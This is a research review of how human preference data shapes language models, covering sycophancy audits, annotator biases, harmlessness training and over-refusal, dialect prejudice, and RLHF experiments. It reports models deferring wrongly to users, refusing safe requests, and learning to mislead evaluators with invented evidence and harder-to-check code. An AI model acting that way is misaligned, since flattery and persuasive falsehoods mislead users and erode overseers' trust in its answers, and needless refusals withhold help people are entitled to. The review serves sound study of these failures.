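In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that five chatbots already in use, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, often deferred to users. When a user questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The developers had trained all five chatbots partly on human feedback, so the researchers then examined some of it.

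They drew 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of crowdworkers' choices. (HH-RLHF also has a harmlessness part, which matters for the training experiments on harmful content.) GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was friendlier and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature contributed to winning:

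$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight $\alpha_i$ comes from fitting the formula to the crowdworkers' choices. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of visible features in place of the reward gap. Using only a short list of describable traits, the formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that the researchers had held back, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

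With everything else equal, even the most influential features each raised an answer's chance of winning only from 50% to about 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. The crowdworkers also favored truthful answers, and this conflicts with agreeing with the user only when the user is wrong.

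The regression doesn't isolate those cases, because an answer that gives a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe and an answer that endorses a conspiracy theory the user believes both match the user's preferences. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that red capes anger bulls. For each one, a language model wrote a paragraph defending it and another refuting it. Five crowdworkers, told not to look anything up, judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 comparisons.

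The crowdworkers usually preferred the refutation, but less reliably for misconceptions that Claude 2 rated as more plausible. This is better evidence about how well people detect falsehoods than about a taste for flattery, because the crowdworkers did not necessarily hold the misconception and so had no particular reason to be pleased by a defence of it. The defence was also unusually persuasive, because a reward model had selected it from 4,096 drafts. Some of the hardest items are disputable, including the claim that the keto diet is safe and effective for weight loss, and the researchers accept that a few of their "misconceptions" may be true.

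The reward model used to train Claude 2 showed a similar weakness. It scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. It usually scored a refutation that explained the error above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time.

### Confident, long and polished answers

A confident tone can also hide errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the models to write assertively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they did not. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, that each group marked as containing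 a factual error.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked errors more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. They marked errors least often in the style where the researchers found them most often. The researchers checked only 300 answers, about 60 for each of five styles, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The evidence that people miss errors in assertive text is much stronger than the evidence that assertive text contains more errors. Cautious answers may have contained fewer errors simply because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

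Unlike Sharma's crowdworkers, these annotators were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They were paid 60 pence per pair and earned a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for several types of error.

A separate group rated the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Their scores correlated with perceived assertiveness (0.68) and with the complexity of the language (0.53). Good answers may also sound more assured, so the correlation alone does not show that tone raised the scores. The hidden instructions are better evidence because they changed the tone directly. Assertive answers scored slightly higher than those written without a style instruction, and cautious answers scored lowest. But telling a model to act unfamiliar with a topic probably makes its answers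 less useful as well as less confident.

In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues asked one group to mark ten types of error and another to rate overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's text lowered it much less. Harmful content had no measurable effect, but it appeared in fewer than 1% of answers, so any effect would have been very hard to detect.

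The experiment also suggests that annotators form a general impression first and let it influence how they judge details. The researchers sometimes showed annotators an answer that a model had written to a different question. Annotators correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though changing the question doesn't change whether a statement is true. Searching for errors first also made annotators' quality scores follow those errors more closely than the scores of people who had not searched.

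Longer answers received higher scores until they became repetitive. Some of this preference is reasonable, since a longer answer often contains more of what the user needs. The study did not isolate the effect of length by holding content fixed. Annotators may also prefer familiar text, a tendency called typicality bias, though this matters mainly for the diversity of answers.

All of these preferences can change. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to reward humility, which probably led them to favour hedged answers. Hosking's crowdworkers, who had no such instruction, preferred confident ones.

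### Agreement with users who are right, and with users who are wrong

A chatbot should agree with a user who is right, but earlier audits often counted such agreement as evidence of sycophancy. This made annotators' preference for agreement look worse than it was. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in a large audit at Meta. They define sycophancy as endorsing something a user says when the answer should have corrected, qualified or resisted it.

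The audit used an AI grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to label each claim by a user as valid, invalid, contested, unsupported or one of three other types. The grader then placed each answer on a seven-step scale of agreement, from strong challenge through neutrality to explicit validation. If a user asks how vaccines cause autism, a reply that the science is "still debated" counts as implicit validation. An answer that leaves out an important objection also counts as more agreeable than a neutral one.

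The researchers applied this method to three datasets:

- HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves.
- Chatbot Arena, a public platform where users vote between answers that usually come from two different models.
- Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries choose among four answers, in a project designed to study diverse values.

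They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept the 41,783 in which the user made a claim. Their main measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. In HH-RLHF these shares were 35.5% and 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The next table gives the overall gaps and the gaps for selected kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
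|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Unsupported, about the user's own character | too few | too few | −7.7% |

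The overall preference for agreement is modest. The share of pairs in which the two answers were equally agreeable ranged from 40% in HH-RLHF to 70% in Community Alignment. Among the remaining pairs, annotators chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier work by Cheng and colleagues that also found only small differences across four datasets.

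Much of the apparent preference for flattery in the combined figures is a preference for answers that confirm something true. In HH-RLHF, the gap in favour of agreement was about 15 points on valid claims and only 3.4 on invalid moral ones. Annotators in Community Alignment slightly favoured agreement with valid claims and tended to favour less agreeable answers when a claim was invalid or unsupported. If people simply rewarded flattery, they would favour agreement about equally whether the user was right or wrong, and they would do so in every dataset.

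Chatbot Arena is a substantial exception. Its users favoured agreement with invalid moral claims by 23.4 points, more than they favoured agreement with valid facts. The gap also grew with the harm that wrong agreement could do, from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, whereas in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias is strongest when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, as in Chatbot Arena, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

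Even if annotators prefer agreement only when the user is right, a reward model trained mostly on examples with correct users may learn to reward agreement in general, including with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that developers check how claims are distributed in a dataset and reweight it before training.

The researchers link the contrast between datasets to the annotation protocol, which is how each project selects annotators and asks for their judgement. A Chatbot Arena voter may pick the answer they personally like, while an annotator in a project about diverse values may think harder about whether an answer is right for other people. This explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their topics, the models that wrote the answers and the number of answers on offer. Community Alignment has the most ties, which lowers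 its gap, but ties cannot explain the whole difference because agreeable answers also won less often in its untied pairs. To isolate the protocol's effect, an experiment would need to change the protocol while keeping the answers the same.

Some of the results for individual kinds of claim are uncertain. The researchers reported kinds of claim with more than 100 comparisons, and near that minimum a gap of −2.3% would be indistinguishable from zero. Three of the researchers, Sheynin, Milli and Nickel, also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the best results.

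The grader is another source of error. On 299 test answers, it agreed with the majority of three researchers 92% of the time about whether the agreement was inappropriate. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged an answer that the majority accepted. The gaps in the table depend on the full seven-step scale, and in a separate test the grader's mistakes were mostly between neighbouring steps. Two other graders found the same overall direction, so the main result does not depend on one model. More broadly, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) find in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that sycophancy researchers do not measure whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic, and struggle to separate sycophancy from related behaviour. The Meta audit is better at separating sycophancy from related behaviour than at measuring how people perceive the answers.

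### Whether the judgements are stable preferences

These audits assume that each recorded judgement expresses a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many judgements do not reflect a stable preference. They draw on research into opinion surveys, including the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. They call an answer that reflects no opinion a non-attitude, and distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever the wording or context brings to mind.

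Asking the same person twice is a better test of whether ratings are reliable than comparing different annotators, who may disagree either at random or for good reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated or very similar items in PRISM, where people score chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rate how harmful requests are on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a person's two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In their main analysis, 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are included, and rises to 55% in a check on a much larger set.

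In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the annotator had scored exactly the same exchange more than once. One annotator gave a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54. The researchers judged 25 of these cases to be non-attitudes, including the greeting, and 14 to be constructed preferences, including the answer about West, which could seem either balanced or evasive. They judged from the content of the exchanges because they could not observe what the annotators were thinking. These counts cover only inconsistent scores, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are overall.

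In PluriHarms, annotators' harm ratings sometimes changed with the wording of a request. One annotator gave a rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

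Random judgements would mainly weaken the training signal. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer answer A, but one judgement in five is random. Annotators then choose A in 66% of comparisons, and the fitted reward gap falls from 0.85 to 0.66. A developer could offset this with somewhat stronger optimisation. Inconsistency that leans in one direction is a bigger problem, because collecting more judgements does not remove it.

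Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that less consistent annotators are also more permissive. For each annotator, they measured how much the harm ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that ratings within a theme varied about as much as ratings in a random group. The half of annotators with lower ratios rated requests as more harmful than the other half did, by 13 points on average. The researchers also conclude that aggregation gives the less consistent annotators' unstable judgements the same weight as everyone else's.

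They report that removing the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. To obtain the labels, they repeatedly drew five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. The label changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half instead of from everyone, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The labels therefore depend on who is in a small panel. But the simulation did not include a randomly chosen half, so it cannot separate flips caused by inconsistency from those that any change of panel would cause.

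The ratio is also an imperfect measure of inconsistency. A theme can contain both innocent and dangerous requests, and a careful annotator should rate them differently. Someone who rates every request about self-harm at 90 has less variation within that theme than someone who rates requests for safety advice differently from requests for methods. Filtering by this ratio may therefore remove some careful annotators along with the careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering would improve a reward model.

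The researchers reject carelessness as the cause of the inconsistencies because they persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. Age, education, politics and other recorded traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers could not easily screen for it in advance. The researchers suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, which they estimate would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

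Ghafouri and colleagues' results come from scores on 100-point scales, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons. Someone who scores a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next might still choose the same answer from a pair both times. The researchers accept that many judgements, particularly between clearly better and worse answers, probably reflect stable preferences. The risk that they don't is greatest for moral, political and ambiguous questions, where the Meta audit also found some of the sharpest differences between datasets.

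### How much of the signal survives training

An audit of preference labels measures the training data, and the effect on the finished model can be much larger or smaller. In Sharma's regression, answers with one of the most influential features won about 56% of comparisons with otherwise equal answers. At $\beta=10$, the reweighting formula would turn an even split between two such answers into 92% to 8%. But real answers differ in many ways at once, and a flattering answer's advantage from agreeing with the user may be offset by being less truthful. The reward model may also fail to learn the annotators' preference, or exaggerate it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list as a limitation that they audited the labels without training a model on them.

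Sharma and colleagues partially traced how the comparisons they audited affect a chatbot's answers, using Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained in part on those comparisons. They tested whether a chatbot would repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. This error became less common when they used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, but more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. An audit of the comparisons could not have predicted that the same reward model would be associated with opposite changes under different methods and starting models.

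Sycophancy was also present before Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, so comparisons cannot be its only source. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 publicly available versions of models from five families, taken from different stages of training. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. Because that further training includes supervised fine-tuning, some of the sycophancy may come from example answers rather than from annotators' comparisons.

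## Training experiments on harmful content

Researchers can measure the effects of preference-based fine-tuning by testing a model before and after it. For harmful content, much of the public evidence comes from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset whose helpfulness comparisons Sharma and colleagues audited for sycophancy. In roughly a quarter of the dataset, crowdworkers compared responses for harmlessness instead. The results depend heavily on which part of the dataset a model is trained on.

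### Separate judgements of helpfulness and harm

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected preference data from crowdworkers. In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. The conversation continued from that reply, but the less harmful one counted as preferred for training. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

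Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, since a workable plan for a robbery is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons picked the less harmful reply much less often than random guessing would, and one trained only on harmlessness comparisons did similarly badly at picking the more helpful reply. Reward models trained on both kinds of data learned both, and large ones did best. Giving harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

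Crowdworkers found it far easier to provoke harmful replies from language models whose rewards were based only on helpfulness data than from models whose rewards were based on both helpfulness and harmlessness data.

Many of the project's earlier models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this happened because training had emphasised harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little. A model can probably earn a very good harmlessness score by replying "I can't answer that" to sensitive requests, which only requires it to recognise them.

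The way the researchers collected the data made this worse. Because each provocative conversation continued from the more harmful reply, the later turns contained few examples of a good response to a dangerous request. The researchers had hoped for what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. Models could learn from the data what to avoid, but not how to respond in this way. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem, and the researchers advised others to have crowdworkers choose the best reply instead of the worst.

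### What models learned from the harmlessness data

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) examined what the crowdworkers had treated as harmful. Most of the provocative prompts concerned racist or offensive language, crime, violence, drugs, sex, privacy or pranks. Others were innocuous, such as a question about what the model would write in alphabet soup. The dataset has no labels for severity, so comparisons on innocuous prompts count as much in training as those about violent crime.

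The researchers then read about 4,200 conversations that ended in a reply marked as less harmful. Only 11.8% of these replies were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the crowdworkers had preferred them because the alternative was worse. Only one researcher judged each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain, but even a large error would leave acceptable replies in the minority. Some later safety datasets reduce the problem of harmful replies being marked as preferred by having annotators also label each reply as safe or unsafe on its own.

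To see what models learn from such data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models that had received no safety training. They used SFT followed by DPO on three versions of the dataset: the helpfulness part alone, the full dataset, and the full dataset minus the prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested the models on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that look similar, such as a question about killing a computer process. The table shows how often each model refused.

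| Prompts and model | Helpfulness part only | Full dataset | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 34% | 23% |
| Safe, Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16% | 17% |
| Safe, OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26% | 21% |
| Unsafe, GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 61% | 49% |
| Unsafe, Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% | 44% | 39% |
| Unsafe, OPT 2.7B | 1.0% | 63% | 59% |

This experiment most clearly separates general preference data from data collected for safety. Models trained on helpfulness data alone refused almost nothing, and adding harmlessness comparisons led to refusals of both unsafe and safe requests. The results fit the InstructGPT finding that a model trained mainly to be helpful became more toxic when the prompt asked for offensive language.

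Some of the apparent gain in safety is probably just models failing to answer. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model says it does not understand. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone. The models seem to have imitated the failed replies that crowdworkers preferred.

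Refusal rates also differed across demographic groups. The researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness part of the dataset, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness part, so models could learn to treat some identity terms as signs of danger.

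Removing the prompts with identity terms lowered the refusal rate for nearly every group, which supports this explanation. But it also made all three models refuse fewer unsafe prompts, so part of the improvement may come from weaker safety training overall.

### Five measures before and after training

Avoiding harm involves more than refusing dangerous requests. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) measured five qualities at each stage of training in three Pythia models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and Llama-7B. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies from about 100,000 HH-RLHF comparisons, then trained separate copies with PPO and DPO. The next table shows how each quality changed from before fine-tuning to after PPO or DPO, averaged over the four models and both methods. The percentages are relative, so a 25% fall would lower an accuracy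 of 40% to 30%.

| Quality | What the test measured | Change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Highest toxicity score among five continuations of a provocative sentence opening | Negligible | None |
| Stereotypes | Share of 1,152 stereotyped statements the model agreed with | Up 150% | SFT |
| Machine ethics | Share of 983 wrongful acts the model did not call wrong | Down 31% | All stages |
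| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions | Down 25% | SFT |
| Privacy | How often the model revealed details it had been told to keep private | Up 12% | PPO and DPO |

Toxicity barely changed overall because the training stages had opposite effects. SFT raised it slightly by training the models to imitate the preferred replies, 5.7% of which scored above 0.5 for toxicity. PPO and DPO then lowered it slightly because the rejected replies were even more toxic, with 8.6% scoring above 0.5. Training on comparisons can therefore reduce a model's toxicity even when imitating the preferred replies increases it.

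Agreement with stereotypes rose from less than 40% of statements to more than 80%. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to sycophancy, because the test presents a statement, such as a slur about a group, and asks whether the model agrees. They explain the privacy result in a similar way. In that test, the user gives the model several people's phone numbers or other details, says they are private, and then asks for one of them. Models trained to be helpful tended to comply with the latest request. The test measures how well a model follows an instruction to keep information secret, but not whether it reveals personal data from its original training text.

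The share of wrongful acts that the models failed to call wrong fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and to 40.3% after DPO. Li and colleagues argue that machine ethics improved because it is closest to what HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were judging. But the models may simply have become more likely to answer "Yes" to any question. Both the stereotype test and the ethics test ask for a "Yes" or a "No", and "Yes" means agreeing with a stereotype in the first and calling an act wrong in the second. All 983 acts in the ethics test were wrong, so a model that always answered "Yes" would get a perfect score. A general drift towards "Yes" could therefore have produced both the study's worst result, on stereotypes, and its best, on ethics. Adding innocent acts to the ethics test would have revealed such a drift.

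The drift cannot explain everything, however. In a first draft of the study, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) scored these tests by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead of reading the written answers. In that draft, DPO raised the largest Pythia model's agreement with stereotypes from 38% to 80% and worsened its machine ethics, lowering the share of wrongful acts the model recognised from 62% to 46%. In the published version, DPO improved machine ethics. DPO also cut privacy leaks in the 2.8-billion-parameter model from 82% to 17% in the draft, whereas the published version reports that DPO increased leaks. The rise in agreement with stereotypes is the most stable finding, since it appears in both versions and with every training method in the larger models.

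Li and colleagues also used influence scores to estimate which training examples had caused the changes. An influence score approximates how a model's performance on a test would change if one training example were given more weight. Some of the examples they highlight support the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues. In one, a user asks whether blonde people are really dumb, and neither the preferred reply nor the rejected one dismisses the idea. But the researchers chose these examples by hand before checking their scores and did not retrain a model without them, so the scores are only suggestive evidence that these examples caused the changes.

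The study is often relevant to claims that RLHF makes models less trustworthy, but its scope is narrow. Li and colleagues call their data "general-purpose", although it includes both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. None of their five tests measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, where Bai and colleagues and Chehbouni and colleagues found the clearest effect of harmlessness data. The models were also small. Li and colleagues expect larger models to show similar trends, but Bai and colleagues found the opposite for truthfulness, using data from the same project. In their large models, RLHF improved TruthfulQA scores, and the gain grew with model size. Bai and colleagues also warned against drawing conclusions about large models from small ones.

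### Prejudice that training leaves in place

Training can also make a model more polite about a group without making it less biased. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made their models write more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but could not tell whether it had reduced the differences between groups. Gender bias in the trained models closely followed the bias in the original language models.

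*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 language models for prejudice that does not depend on any mention of race. The researchers inserted short texts in African American English or Standard American English into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how probable each model made adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". One text begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard counterpart begins "I am so happy". In one set of 2,019 pairs, the two texts had the same meaning and differed only in dialect.

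The models associated African American English with adjectives more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans recorded from people since 1933. They also matched its speakers to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for Standard American English. When the defendant had committed murder, they favoured the death penalty in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. Tests with Appalachian English and with misspelt text suggested that the cause was not a general bias against dialects or errors.

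To estimate the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. They rated the models' five strongest associations from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When prompts named African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When prompts suggested race only through dialect, it stayed about the same, moving from −1.15 to −1.03.

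Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback widens the gap between what models openly say and what they covertly associate. Their figures support this, but the gap grew because the open statements improved. They also write that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but their comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 does not establish this because the small increase they found was not statistically significant. With only nine prompt wordings per model, the test could have missed a modest change in either direction. The two models may also differ in ways other than human feedback.

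This is probably because preference training changes only what annotators have a chance to compare. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common preference datasets contain no examples that would train a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Rewards may even be higher for the standard dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American English and were on average 4% less accurate on it.

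Later work found the prejudice in newer models too. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate the same 2,019 pairs of texts on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. When the models rated each text alone, they favoured Standard American English on nearly every trait, though mostly by small or moderate amounts. When they rated both texts together, the differences generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants creates this kind of comparison.

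Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse in side-by-side ratings, and they present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues named the racial group, not the dialect. A model can learn to describe African Americans favourably and still rate a text labelled as African American English as less articulate. All three newer models had already been fine-tuned, so the study shows that the bias remains after current training, but not whether training increased or reduced it.

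To reduce the gap between a model's scores for two versions of a text, Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions the score it had originally given the standard one. When the model rated texts separately, this training narrowed the gap on about half of the traits but widened it on others. The results for side-by-side ratings were inconsistent.

### Refusals as lost information

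Over-refusal improves many safety scores. A model that declines every question produces no toxic text and reveals no private details, but a user with a legitimate question learns nothing. Anthropic (2023) reported that models trained with its next method, Constitutional AI, were much less evasive than those trained with standard RLHF and often explained why they refused. In tests with crowdworkers, they were both more helpful and more harmless, so some of the earlier conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness came from the way Anthropic had trained its models.

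In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained with a method it calls safe completions. Its earlier safety training had taught models to either answer fully or refuse, depending on the request. The new method instead scores the model's answer, penalising unsafe content more heavily the more dangerous it is, and otherwise rewarding helpfulness. A model can therefore earn a high reward by explaining in general terms how a disease spreads while leaving out laboratory instructions. OpenAI reported gains in both safety and helpfulness, especially on questions that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes.

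Recent measurements suggest that models now rarely refuse harmless requests outright on the older tests. In August 2026, Jordan (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026) ran six commercial models on thousands of harmless prompts from existing over-refusal tests and found that the classic tests left little room for improvement. The remaining refusals are partly a matter of chance. Jordan put the refused prompts to the models four more times, leaving out the openly harmful ones. Each model had between 9 and 144 prompts that it answered on some attempts and refused on others, so a user might get an answer just by asking again in a new conversation.

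Ordinary medical questions rarely cause refusals either. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 questions to several models in each of nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44%, or about 16 of 3,600 prompts, and 14 of those refusals were in Swahili or Zulu. Refusals may therefore mainly affect speakers of particular languages, though these numbers are small.

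Models still refuse some requests, often because of their form rather than their topic. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same subject. The models then answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. Users who take a refusal as final get nothing, though they could often get at least the background by rephrasing the question.

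The move to partial answers also makes lost information harder to measure. *HealMed* counted a response as a refusal only when it gave no substantive information, and Jordan's judges recorded partial answers separately from refusals. If a model gives a patient general advice but leaves out the dose they asked about, the omission doesn't show up in a count of refusals. Measuring that loss would require checking whether each answer contains the information the user needed and could safely have been told.

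## Training experiments on accuracy and confidence

Hosking and colleagues found that people overlook many errors in confident answers. A model trained on people's judgements could therefore earn a higher reward by making fewer errors or by making errors that are harder to spot. To tell which happens, researchers need tasks with known answers and people who judge the model's work without knowing them.

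### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks in the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the model picks one of two possible answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argues for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all of the dataset's tests for that problem (34 on average).

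The researchers began with Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. They used SFT to teach each model its task, then trained it with PPO on one of these rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar answers and arguments.
- For reading, a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, an automatic reward that a program earned by passing the two easiest tests.

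For programming, an automatic reward replaced human judgements, which were too scarce to train on. In a pilot study, people checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average. The automatic reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

Wen and colleagues then had people judge answers from before and after RLHF. They hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork for reading, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and used 10 students for programming, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering. After a trial round, they had dropped 10 of 45 reading evaluators and 10 of 20 programmers for reasons such as low accuracy, carelessness or cheating. The evaluators did not know which model had written an answer and never saw the same question twice.

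The reading evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, or $30 to $60 an hour if they used the full time. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code and write their own tests. They earned from $1 for a wrong verdict given with full confidence to $9 for a correct one. The next table gives the results for 250 questions per task.

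| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, automatic | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved more answers after RLHF, but correctness barely rose. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the model's accuracy cannot explain the increase.

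Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors on the trained model's answers, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain it either. The programmers also tried slightly harder on the trained model's programs, taking 558 seconds on each compared with 540 before RLHF, and writing more tests.

The evaluators' comments suggest that before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself or invented evidence that had little to do with its answer, while afterwards it argued consistently and invented evidence that seemed relevant. One argument about academic publishing convinced the evaluator with made-up economic statistics. After RLHF, the programming model wrote code that was harder to follow and had fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators look for first. One wrong program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset.

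### What the reward model could not see

Wen and colleagues describe their method as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disputed this description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025). They found that the reward model for the reading task received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the passage. It therefore could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones.

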